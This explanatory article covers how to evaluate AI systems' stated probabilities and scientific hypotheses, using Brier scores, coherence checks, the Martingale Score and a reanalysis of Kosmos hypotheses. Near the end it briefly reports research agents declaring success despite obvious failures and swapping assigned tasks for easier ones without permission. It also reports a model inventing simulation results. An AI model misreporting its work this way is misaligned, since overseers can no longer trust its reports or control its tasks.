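An AI system can base its answer on the evidence and still be far too sure of it. Stated probabilities make this fault measurable because they imply how often the system should be wrong. Suppose System F makes 20 unrelated claims with 95% confidence in each, and six turn out to be false. If 95% had been the right level of confidence, six or more errors would occur in only about one in 3,000 such sets. System G makes the same claims with 70% confidence, which implies about six errors, so the results show that System F judged its evidence badly but System G did not.

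### The Brier score over many claims

If claims like these come true 70% of the time, the two systems get these Brier scores, where lower is better:

| | When the claim is true | When the claim is false | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| System G (says 70%) | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| System F (says 95%) | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.27 |

System F scores better on every claim that proves true, which is 70% of them, but it loses overall because its penalty on the other 30% is so large. Over ten claims, it still has a 15% chance of finishing ahead, which happens if at least nine prove true. An evaluator who calculates the Brier score for a single claim is therefore still grading mostly by outcome. Forecasting tests such as WorldReasoner collect a probability with every answer, so their organisers can average scores over many answers.

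If a claim has a probability *q* of being true and the system says *p*, then:

*average Brier score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²*

The first part is the penalty for uncertainty, which is 0.21 for both systems. The second part is the extra penalty for stating the wrong probability, which is zero for System G and 0.0625 for System F. A system gets its best average score by stating the probability it actually holds, not an exaggerated one.

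### Calibration and resolution

System G is well calibrated, but calibration alone is a weak test. In the drug example, one in four drugs at this stage succeeds. A system that gives every drug a 25% chance is perfectly calibrated, yet it cannot help anyone choose between two drugs. It lacks resolution, the ability to separate likely claims from unlikely ones.

The Brier score covers both qualities. If *b* is the base rate, and the evaluator groups together all forecasts with the same stated probability, then:

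*average Brier score = calibration error − resolution + b(1 − b)*

When claims are grouped by their stated probability, calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's probability and the share of its claims that come true. Resolution is the average squared gap between that share and the base rate.

Suppose System A forecasts many drugs, using their pilot trials. About 27.5% of drugs do well in the pilot, and System A gives them a 73% chance. It gives the others 7%. If the figures behind these forecasts are right, both ways of forecasting have no calibration error, but System A scores much better:

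| | Calibration error | Resolution | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 25% | 0 | 0 | 0.188 |
| System A | 0 | 0.086 | 0.101 |

A more useful forecast can be worse calibrated. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave with 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope, which is perfectly calibrated because one of the 100 will. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, because one of the five favourites wins, which is 20% rather than the predicted 10%. But the second forecaster has a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099).

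Brier scores are hard to compare across sets of questions. A forecaster who always gives the correct base rate scores 0.25 when half of the events happen, but 0.0475 when only 5% do. An evaluator should compare a system's score with the score that forecaster would get on the same questions.

### How well calibrated are frontier models?

The largest recent failure comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed problems that were unclear or already solved, leaving 87. The model put its average chance of settling these at 61.7%, but settled nine (10.3%) in about three weeks of work. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for predicting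 50% every time.

The probabilities still helped rank the problems. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, but only 5 of the other 70. A typical mistake was to treat a promising reduction of the problem as if it were nearly a proof.

The size of the gap partly reflects how the problems were chosen. The model picked problems on which its confidence was high, and selecting this way will include many on which its confidence was too high. It would probably look less overconfident on problems chosen by someone else.

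Results on ordinary questions are better but uneven. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from 2025 and early 2026 on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Lower scores are better, and guessing among the four options while stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367. These scores also depend on how many questions a model got right, so they do not measure calibration alone.

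Some models are not confident enough. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four models forecast all 104 matches before kick-off. The results each model rated most likely happened more often than it predicted. This may reflect the tournament more than the models, because favourites also won more often than the betting odds implied. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest calibration error of the four but the worst Brier score, although the four Brier scores were close. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), football forecasts averaged over seven model versions showed no consistent bias in either direction.

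On other tasks, confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on working out an author's age. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong.

More reasoning does not reliably help. On ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 scored better with standard or high reasoning effort than with low. But the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that reasoning versions of models were worse calibrated on prediction markets, because longer deliberation raised their confidence without adding evidence.

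Calibration therefore varies too much between tasks for an evaluator to assume that a model is right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. The evaluator has to measure calibration on questions similar to the one at hand. A poorly calibrated model may also have better information about its own accuracy than its stated confidence suggests. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated estimates of accuracy in models' internal activations, but these were almost unrelated to the models' stated confidence.

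### Probabilities that do not fit together

Measuring calibration takes many outcomes, which a research group waiting two years for a diabetes trial does not have. But the group can ask the system several related questions now and check whether the answers are coherent, meaning that the probabilities could all be correct at once.

| Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|
| A claim and its opposite add up to 100% | 60% that the drug beats the placebo, 50% that it does not |
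| A narrower claim is never more likely than a broader one that includes it | 30% that blood sugar falls by at least 5%, 40% that it falls by at least 10% |
| The chance of two events is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first | 70% that the drug beats the placebo, 80% that regulators approve it if it does, 65% that both happen (it should be 56%) |

The usual argument for these rules involves bets. A system that gives the drug a 60% chance of beating the placebo should accept $0.60 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it does. If the system also gives the opposite result a 50% chance, it should pay $0.50 for a ticket on that. The two tickets cost $1.10 together and exactly one will pay $1, so the system loses $0.10 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) builds on the mathematician Bruno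 de Finetti's theorem that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can construct a Dutch book against it.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a test with ten rules. They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Answers from separate sessions always differ a little, so they counted a violation as a failure only if it was at least as bad as giving 50% to a claim and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, then a leading reasoning model, failed the check on opposites for 58% of pairs based on prediction-market questions.

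Forecasters that were more coherent overall also tended to have better Brier scores. Following the rule for two events correlated most strongly with better scores, at 0.92 on market questions and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the rule on opposites, the correlation was 0.60 on market questions but −0.36 on news questions. The two rules may differ because a system can satisfy the rule on opposites by answering 50% to every question, but this breaks the rule for two events, since 50% of 50% is 25%. The correlations come from a small group of models, and better models may just be better at both coherence and forecasting.

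Newer models are mostly coherent when they can see their earlier answers. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested three models on 30 sets of related questions. When the questions were asked in separate chats, more than half of the answers broke the coherence rule being tested, for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions were asked in the same chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 10% of the sets and Gemma 4 31B failed on one of the 30. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* also found that most models gave consistent probabilities to the possible outcomes of an event.

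An evaluator should therefore ask the related questions in separate sessions. In a single chat, a model can calculate new numbers to fit its earlier answers, which shows that it can apply the rules but not that its estimates about the drug are stable.

### Coherent but wrong

Coherent probabilities can still be badly wrong. System B gave the diabetes drug a 7% chance of working and a 93% chance of failing. These add up to 100%, but both came from a misread table. Andrews makes the general point that coherence guarantees that some set of beliefs fits the answers, but not that those beliefs are any good.

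Making a forecaster more coherent may not make it more accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove contradictions. The forecasts became more coherent on the rules used for the adjustment, but they did not reliably become more coherent on the other rules or more accurate.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had more success with a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They trained a smaller model to read the forecasts and reasoning for a group of related questions, then revise the probabilities together. This removed 82% to 90% of the incoherence, depending on the rule, and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Without the written reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. A language model without this training made the forecasts perfectly coherent but about 4% less accurate.

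The reasoning probably matters because a contradiction shows that at least one number is wrong, but not which one. If a system gives a drug a 60% chance of working and a 50% chance of failing, the right chance of success might be 60%, 50% or something else. A contradiction is therefore a good reason to look at the evidence again, but changing the numbers until they add up does not fix the judgement.

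### Changes of mind when the right answer is known

An evaluator can also test how a system changes its probabilities as evidence arrives. When the starting probabilities and likelihoods are known, Bayes' rule gives the exact answer for comparison. Filbry and colleagues built such a test using invented proteins. They gave the models the starting probability of each of eight protein classes and the probability distributions behind six possible experiments. The models had to update their probabilities after each result.

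Without a reasoning mode, newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning on, their probabilities were very close to those given by Bayes' rule. A harder version of the task required a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes made up simulation results. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and closely matched the correct probabilities.

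These results show that models can do the calculation when someone supplies the likelihoods. In most scientific arguments, estimating the likelihoods is the hard part, and nobody has an exact answer to compare with.

### The Martingale Score

We can test how a forecaster changes its beliefs without using outcomes or likelihoods. If a rational forecaster expected to be more confident tomorrow, it would already be more confident today. Its possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must therefore average to its present one. Before System A reads the pilot trial, it gives the drug a 25% chance. It expects a good pilot with probability 27.5%, which would raise its belief to 73%, and a bad one with probability 72.5%, which would lower it to 7%, so the weighted average is 25%.

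Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test for it by fitting a straight line to a system's beliefs on many questions:

*change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error*

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score. It should be close to zero, because a starting belief should not predict whether it will rise or fall. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise and low beliefs tend to fall, so changes tend to reinforce the starting belief. He et al. call this belief entrenchment.

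Suppose a system considers four questions:

| Starting belief | Later belief | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | +0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | +0.06 |

The average starting belief is 0.5 and the average change is zero. To get the slope, the evaluator multiplies each starting belief's distance from 0.5 by the change, adds up the results, and divides by the sum of the squared distances:

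*M = (0.018 + 0.002 + 0.002 + 0.018) / (0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09) = 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.2*

Each extra 10 percentage points of starting belief therefore predicts 2 more points of upward change. With only four questions, this pattern could be due to chance, so He and colleagues used more than 100 questions for each score.

The six models tested, all from 2024 and 2025, were GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4. They forecast events from prediction sites, judged opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decided whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. In the debates about forecasts, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

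He and colleagues also varied the instructions, which provides a check on the measure itself. A model told to argue only for its existing belief should get a higher score. These are the average scores per reasoning step across the six models:

| Instruction | Forecasts | ChangeMyView | Paper decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider that you may be wrong | 0.018 | 0.095 | 0.087 |
| None | 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.086 |
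| Argue only for your existing belief | 0.062 | 0.112 | −0.002 |

The results for forecasts were as expected, but the instructions made little difference on ChangeMyView, and one-sided arguing lowered the average score for paper decisions to zero. The evidence that the score measures entrenchment is therefore much stronger for forecasts than for the other two tasks.

The link with accuracy is also clearest for forecasts. Combinations of model and instruction with Martingale Scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. With step-by-step reasoning, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to one slightly worse. These forecasts were about as accurate as always saying 50%, so the link may not hold for today's much better forecasters. He and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a link for paper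 decisions, where the conference's verdict is a noisy standard.

The score is also hard to interpret because it is based on GPT-4o's estimates, not the models' own stated probabilities. He et al. had GPT-4o read each reasoning trace as an independent observer and give its own estimate after every step. A positive score may therefore show that one-sided reasoning moved GPT-4o's estimates, even if the confidence of the model that wrote it did not increase.

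### What a score of zero can hide

A system that never changes its mind has a perfect Martingale Score of zero, because every change is zero. So does a system that always changes its belief by half as much as it should. For example, if System A went from 25% to only 49% after a good pilot and to 16% after a bad one, its expected later belief would still be 25%. The survey of forecasting agents reports that models often make this kind of error, changing their forecasts too little when they see new evidence. A system that raised or lowered its forecasts at random, without reading the evidence, could also score zero.

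A score above zero, however, doesn't always mean that the reasoning was bad. Suppose a model's quick first answers are too cautious, and careful reasoning moves them from 60% to 80% and from 40% to 20%. If 80% and 20% are the right figures, the reasoning has improved the forecasts, but the score is strongly positive because the first answers were too close to 50%.

Errors in measuring the starting beliefs push the score in the opposite direction. Suppose a system's belief stays at 50% on every question, but the first measurement gives 40% on half of the questions and 60% on the rest. If the second measurement is correct, the beliefs first measured at 40% seem to rise and those measured at 60% seem to fall. The score is −1, even though the system's beliefs never changed.

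Smaller errors can hide real entrenchment. If random error accounts for 10% of the variation in measured starting beliefs, a perfectly rational system will score about −0.10, and the system with a true score of 0.2 will score only 0.08. The distortion is smaller if the judge makes the same error at the start and the end, because the error cancels out when the change is calculated. In He and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's estimates correlated with those of other judges at 0.72 to 0.88, so some error is likely.

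An evaluator can reduce this problem by measuring each starting belief twice, in separate sessions, then using one measurement as the starting belief in the regression and the other only to calculate the change. If the two measurements' errors are independent, random error will no longer make a rational system look as if it regularly backs away from its own beliefs, though the slope will be somewhat too close to zero.

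## Assessing a hypothesis that an experiment has refuted

Suppose an AI system proposes that blocking a certain protein will lower blood sugar, and gives this hypothesis a 56% chance of being true. A laboratory blocks the protein in diabetic mice, and their blood sugar stays the same. This result doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is false or, if it is, whether the system reasoned badly in proposing it, so an evaluator has to investigate both questions.

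### Did the hypothesis fail, or the test?

The hypothesis predicts something about these mice only if we also assume that the compound reached the protein, that the dose was high enough to block it, and that the blood tests were accurate. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false, but we can't determine which by logic alone. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem.

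When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the theory or in another assumption used to make the prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates this with two planets. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers tried the same approach when Mercury's orbit didn't fit, and proposed a planet called Vulcan between Mercury and the Sun. There was no such planet. The theory was at fault, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the orbit.

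Sometimes a measurement is accurate but scientists misinterpret it. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, discusses Prout's theory that all atoms are built from hydrogen atoms, so that atomic weights should be whole numbers. The chemist Stas seemed to refute it by measuring chlorine's atomic weight at 35.5. But this counted against Prout only if purified chlorine was a single uniform substance, and natural chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes with weights close to 35 and 37.

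The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that people can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, if they change enough of their other beliefs. Larry Laudan replied that this may be possible without being reasonable. The encyclopedia partly defends Quine, because standards of reasonableness are also beliefs that people can revise. But an evaluator who accepts ordinary standards of evidence can still ask how likely each fault is.

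Bayes' rule then shows how much a negative result should count. Suppose the mouse experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (its statistical power) and a 5% chance of reporting an effect that isn't there. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 20/95, or 0.21, which lowers the hypothesis from 56% to 21%. Weaker experiments lower it less:

| Negative result | Probability of the hypothesis afterwards |
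|---|---|
| 80% power, and the compound reached the protein | 21% |
| 30% power, and the compound reached the protein | 48% |
| 80% power, but an even chance that the compound never reached the protein | 43% |
| Two independent experiments like the one in the first row | 5% |

### Checking the experiment

A positive control shows whether the experiment could have detected an effect. In this case, the laboratory could give some of the mice a standard diabetes drug. If their blood sugar doesn't fall either, something is wrong with the experiment.

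The laboratory should also measure whether the compound reached its target. *A Critique of the Drug Discovery and Phase 3 Clinical Programs* (Karran and Hardy, 2014) reviewed six Alzheimer's treatments aimed at the amyloid protein, all of which missed their main goals in large trials. One of them, tarenflurbil, was meant to reduce production of a harmful form of amyloid. In cells, it needed a concentration of about 250 micromolar to have half its maximum effect, but researchers measured only about 1 to 2.6 micromolar in mouse brains. A trial with 1,684 patients then found no benefit. This is a good reason to give up on tarenflurbil, but it is weak evidence about whether reducing amyloid would help.

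A trial can also be too small. *Beyond the P Value* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a lung cancer trial that planned to enrol 363 patients but stopped at 219 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The death rate was 14% lower with the new treatment, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance 36% of the time if the treatment had no effect.

In a kidney cancer trial of the drug pazopanib, 51% of the placebo patients switched to pazopanib after their cancer progressed, so the two groups' treatment became more alike. In the ordinary analysis, the death rate was 9% lower in the pazopanib group, a difference that could easily have been chance. After a statistical adjustment for the switching, it was about 50% lower. The adjusted figure is reliable only if the researchers accounted for everything that affected both who switched and who survived.

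Li and colleagues classify some failed trials as false negatives, meaning the treatment works but the trial did not detect the benefit. One example is a liver cancer trial with a *p*-value of 0.023, just above the trial's threshold of 0.019. This result makes a benefit more plausible but does not establish one, so "inconclusive" would be a safer label.

Replication helps rule out bad luck and one-off mistakes. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), the philosopher Karl Popper counts a theory as falsified only if scientists find a reproducible effect that contradicts it. But a second laboratory using the same compound and dose may repeat the first one's mistake.

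### Finding the cause of the failure

If the experiment was sound and the hypothesis is probably false, the evaluator can look for the cause. There are six main possibilities, and more than one can apply:

| Cause | What the evaluator finds | Was the reasoning at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The available evidence was misleading, and the stated probability allowed for this | No |
| Evidence not yet available | A discovery after the cut-off date changes the calculation | No |
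| Missed source | A reasonable search would have found an important paper or registry entry | Yes |
| Bad starting probability | The success rate came from the wrong kind of case | Yes, if a better rate was available |
| Faulty inference | The system misread or double-counted evidence, or drew a conclusion that didn't follow | Yes |
| Overstated confidence | The evidence supports the hypothesis, but less strongly than the system stated | Yes |

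The evaluator should consider chance last, because it can explain the failure of any hypothesis that was given a probability below 100%. It is a good explanation only if the evaluator has looked for other causes and not found them. If the system has a long record, the evaluator can also check whether its hypotheses keep failing more often than its stated probabilities imply. If they do, bad luck is not a plausible explanation.

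When the evaluator finds a fault, the next step is to correct it and redo the calculation. Suppose the system started the protein hypothesis at 20%, but only 5% of comparable proteins turn out to be useful drug targets. With the same evidence, the lower starting probability would reduce the answer from 56% to 21%, so the fault made a probable failure look like a probable success. A fault that changed the answer by only one or two percentage points would explain very little of the system's error.

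The evaluator shouldn't rely on an AI agent's own account of what went wrong. In one trace from Ríos-García and colleagues, an agent running a molecular simulation mistook a directory for a file. It blamed the simulation's "lost atoms" on the heating rate and revised none of its six hypotheses after three errors.

### Grading the same two reports after failure and success

The 56% came from two findings that supported the protein as a drug target. The starting probability was 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. The first finding has a likelihood ratio of 4, and the second has a ratio of 3. If the findings were independent, their combined ratio would be 4 × 3 = 12, which would raise the odds to 12 to 4, or a 75% chance that the target works.

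But both findings came from the same dataset, so a quirk in that dataset could have produced both. Suppose past cases show how often working and useless targets produce findings like these:

| | Working targets | Useless targets | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First finding | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Second finding | 75% | 25% | 3 |
| Both, if independent | 60% | 5% | 12 |
| Both, when they share a dataset | 60% | 12% | 5 |

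Useless targets produce both findings 12% of the time instead of 5%, so together the findings multiply the odds by only 5. That brings the odds to 5 to 4, a probability of 56%. Once the first finding is known, the second multiplies the odds by only 1.25.

Suppose one report gave a target a 56% chance of working and another gave it 75%, and later experiments show beyond reasonable doubt that it does not work. The 56% report used all the available evidence and counted it correctly, so its reasoning was sound and its conclusion was wrong by chance. The 75% report wrongly treated the findings as independent, and this double-counting inflated its estimate. Without the mistake, the estimate would have been 56%, which still favors the target, so the double-counting explains the extra 19 points but not the wrong conclusion. The mistake could still have been expensive, because a company that funds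 only targets with at least a 60% chance of working would have funded this one at 75% but not at 56%.

If the target had worked, the grades for reasoning would be the same. The 56% report would be a success that the evidence supported, and the 75% report would be a lucky success, although only partly lucky because the evidence did favour the target. The Brier scores would change places:

| | Grade for reasoning | Brier score if the target fails | Brier score if it works | Expected average |
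|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% report | Sound | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 75% report | Careless | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

The expected average assumes that targets with this evidence work 56% of the time. The difference between the reports is only about 0.04 before rounding, so a few results would not reliably show which method was better. An evaluator who reads the reports can find the double-counting immediately.

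These grades depend on the information available to each system. If the two findings appeared in separate papers with no indication that they shared a dataset, 75% would have been a sound estimate at the time. The evaluator also has to check how the other report reached 56%. A system could make two mistakes, starting from 10% and multiplying the odds by 12, and still get 57%, which is almost the right answer.

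### What a false hypothesis can be worth

A hypothesis can be false and still lead to a useful experiment. The particle theory of light implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the opposite. This let the physicist Foucault test them against each other, and the result favoured the wave theory. Duhem pointed out that the experiment counted against the whole set of assumptions behind the particle theory, not necessarily against the idea of particles. Even so, scientists learned much more from it than they could have from a result that both theories predicted.

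A negative result can also rule out an option. Li and colleagues describe a lung cancer trial in which median survival was 21.4 months for patients given ipilimumab with pembrolizumab, compared with 21.9 months for those given pembrolizumab without it. The combination also caused more side effects, so doctors learned not to use it for such patients. In the blood sugar example, suppose there was a 56% chance that the first protein was the right target, a 30% chance that a second protein was, and a 14% chance that neither was. Ruling out the first raises the chance that the second is the right target from 30% to 68%.

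The failed prediction may be useful if nobody can explain why it failed. Vulcan, the planet proposed to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, did not exist, but the anomaly later became evidence for general relativity.

The evaluator should grade this usefulness separately from the reasoning, because a careless report can lead to a good experiment. Ideally, the evaluator grades it before the result is known, by asking what we would learn from each possible outcome. "This protein is involved in diabetes" scores poorly because almost any result would fit it. "Blocking this protein will lower blood sugar by at least 10% within four weeks" scores better because a well-run experiment could count strongly against it.

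### When a defence becomes an excuse

If every failure can be useful, and every experiment can be at fault, a system may never have to admit a mistake. In *Falsifiability*, Popper lists four ways to protect a theory from an unwelcome result. Each has an equivalent for the failed drug target:

| Way of protecting the theory | Example | How to make it a fair defence |
|---|---|---|
| Add an assumption | "The compound never reached the protein." | Measure how much of it reached the protein |
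| Change a definition | "By 'works', I meant that it raises insulin." | Treat this as a new hypothesis and test it |
| Doubt the experimenter | "The laboratory made a mistake." | Have another laboratory repeat the experiment |
| Doubt the theorist | "Someone will show that the hypothesis never predicted this." | Show it now |

Popper's rule is to accept an added assumption only if it makes the theory easier to test. The proposal of an eighth planet met this standard because it gave astronomers a place to look. The proposal of Vulcan met it too, so a defence can be legitimate and still be wrong. As an exception, Popper says scientists may attribute a single odd measurement to error if nobody can repeat it.

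Lakatos judges a series of changes to a theory instead of a single change. The series is progressive if each new version predicts more than the last and some of the new predictions come true. It is degenerating if the changes only explain away failures. Unlike Popper, he argues that scientists should not drop a theory until they have a better one, because every theory has some results that don't fit.

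An evaluator can accept much of this and still require the system to lower its stated probability from 56% to 21%. A laboratory may have good reason to keep working on a target with a 21% chance, especially if it has nothing better.

Bayes' rule also limits how much a failed prediction can be blamed on an assumption. Suppose that before the mouse experiment, the system gave a 5% chance that the compound would fail to reach the protein. After the negative result, that chance should rise to about 9%. If the system raises it to 50% without any new measurement, it is blaming the assumption more than the result justifies. This check works only if the system records its assumptions and their probabilities before the experiment.

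Medical researchers face the same problem when a treatment fails overall but seems to work in some patients. Li and colleagues cite gefitinib, which failed in a general group of lung cancer patients but later proved effective in those with mutations in the gene *EGFR*. But a useless treatment tested in 20 independent subgroups, with a 5% false-positive rate in each, has a 64% chance of seeming to work in at least one. Li and colleagues therefore advise extreme caution with evidence from subgroups alone. A new trial in the promising subgroup would be a fair test.

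AI research agents sometimes avoid admitting failure. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried four times to have AI agents produce a machine-learning paper without human help. Three attempts failed, and agents repeatedly declared success despite obvious failures. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examined 64 submissions by nine agents on open research problems and found that agents accepted results that contradicted their claims and replaced the assigned task with an easier one without permission. Replacing the task is much like changing a definition after seeing the result.

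Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that agents should mainly look for ways a claim could fail. They reason that an agent can quickly produce many analyses and report the favourable ones, but may never run the one that would have refuted the claim. Requiring this search would also give an evaluator a record of what the agent tried.

When an agent decides its own verdicts, an evaluator needs more than a good record to judge its reasoning. The protocol in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* records the starting belief, tests, evidence and verdict for every hypothesis, which is most of what a review needs. In its experiments, the agent judged every hypothesis with a starting belief above 70% to be supported. The agent may have been confident only when it had good reason, or it may have interpreted the evidence to fit its expectations. An evaluator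 could check by giving the evidence to a separate judge who isn't told the agent's starting belief.

### Testing three hypotheses from Kosmos

Kosmos is an AI system that searches the literature, analyses data and proposes scientific hypotheses. In its developers' report, *Kosmos* (2025), experts marked a sample of its statements as supported, refuted or unsure. When an expert was unsure because a statement was unclear, the developers clarified it and asked for a definite verdict. This makes a score easy to calculate but leaves no category for a clear claim that the data cannot settle.

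Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, tested three of its hypotheses about radiation biology independently. They asked whether the genes that Kosmos had chosen did better than genes chosen at random from the same data:

| Prediction | Result for Kosmos's genes | Random choices that did at least as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of five DNA-damage genes predicts how strongly cells respond through the protein p53 | Correlation of −0.40 in 4 cell lines | 75.6% | False |
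| Activity of the gene *OGT* predicts how strongly radiation turns down a group of genes | Correlation of 0.23 in 16 cell lines | 34.1% | Not significant |
| Activity of the gene *CDO1* predicts how strongly radiation turns up another group | Correlation of 0.70 in 16 cell lines | 0.39% | Well supported |
| A 12-gene score predicts when prostate cancer returns | Concordance of 0.613 in 248 patients | 1.66% | Plausible but uncertain |

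The second and third rows are two parts of one hypothesis. Nusrat and Nusrat did not grade Kosmos's reasoning separately, but we can partly judge it from their results.

The DNA-damage hypothesis is more accurately called "not supported", the phrase in the paper's abstract, than "false". Four cell lines can be ranked in 24 orders, and two of these give a perfect correlation, positive or negative. Even a perfect result would occur by chance 8.3% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The experiment could not have supported the hypothesis, so the lack of support is weak evidence against it. Kosmos's reasoning still deserves a low grade, because it presented the link as an interesting discovery when the data were no better than chance. That claim would be overconfident even if the hypothesis turned out to be true.

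Kosmos claimed more about *OGT* than the reanalysis supports, but the reanalysis does not rule out a link. With 16 cell lines, a correlation has to be about 0.5 to pass an ordinary 5% test, so the test could easily miss a weaker but real link. Nusrat and Nusrat also reconstructed the gene groups themselves, and a different grouping might give a different correlation.

*CDO1* is the best result, but whether it is "well supported" depends on how Kosmos found it. Out of 10,000 random genes, about 39 did at least as well. If Kosmos chose *CDO1* from the literature before looking at the data, this is strong evidence. If it searched thousands of genes and picked one of the best, we would expect a high correlation even if none of the genes mattered. Nusrat and Nusrat think that Kosmos used both the literature and the data. They tested the hypothesis on the dataset that Kosmos had already analysed,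 so they confirmed the calculation but did not show that the link holds elsewhere. A correlation also doesn't show that *CDO1* controls the response. Kosmos deserves credit for a promising lead, but full marks for its reasoning only if it made these limits clear.

The result for the prostate cancer score is uncertain because two comparisons with random 12-gene scores conflict. Kosmos's score beat more than 98% of the random scores on concordance, the chance of correctly ranking which of two patients relapses first. But 37.4% of the random scores had at least as large an effect on relapse risk per one-unit increase. According to the paper's abstract, the second comparison means that the score has no predictive signal, but the results section describes a "genuine signal".

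Comparing the scores by concordance is more informative than comparing the effects of a one-unit increase. Those effects depend on how much each score varies between patients, and the paper does not describe putting the scores on a common scale. Concordance avoids this problem because it depends only on how a score ranks the patients. But if Kosmos chose the 12 genes using the same 248 patients, that choice could still explain the score's advantage over random genes. It is reasonable to claim that the score has some predictive value, but claiming that these 12 genes are special would go beyond the evidence.

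The best next step for all of these hypotheses is to test them on new data, with the genes and the analysis fixed in advance. The new test of the DNA-damage hypothesis also needs many more cell lines.

### Ratings from thousands of scientists

Most AI-generated hypotheses never get even this much testing, so researchers often rely on opinions about which ones are promising. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints to rate AI-generated hypotheses about the problems their preprints addressed. The 26 AI models were given each problem and its background but not the scientists' own hypotheses. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings covering novelty, feasibility, the probability of being true, and whether they would adopt the idea.

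Bao and colleagues then asked three AI judges to rate hypotheses on the same scale. No judge's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any measure. The judges tended to give everything a middling-to-good score, and encouraging them to use the extremes helped only a little. Asked to pick which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated as more probable, the judge with web search was right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing.

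A small model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings did better, agreeing with them on probability 67% of the time in both biology and social science. For comparison, conference reviewers doing a different task, choosing the better of two papers, agreed 61% of the time. The untrained judges date from 2025, so newer ones may also do better.

These figures measure agreement with scientists, not accuracy, because nobody tested the hypotheses. Scientists gave higher probabilities to hypotheses that resembled their own. This could be bias, but they had also finished their studies and knew the results, which the AI judges did not. The scientists may therefore have been right more often than the judges without reasoning better. To find out whether either group can recognise a good hypothesis, an evaluator needs ratings from before the experiment and results from after it.

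The survey also found that every model proposed fewer null hypotheses, such as "this gene has no effect", than the human authors did. Published abstracts also tend to lack null results. From 2010 to 2025, an average of 74% of medical abstracts and 77% of social science abstracts reported none. The share had been falling but rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Bao and colleagues attribute the rise to language models, although the timing alone cannot prove it.

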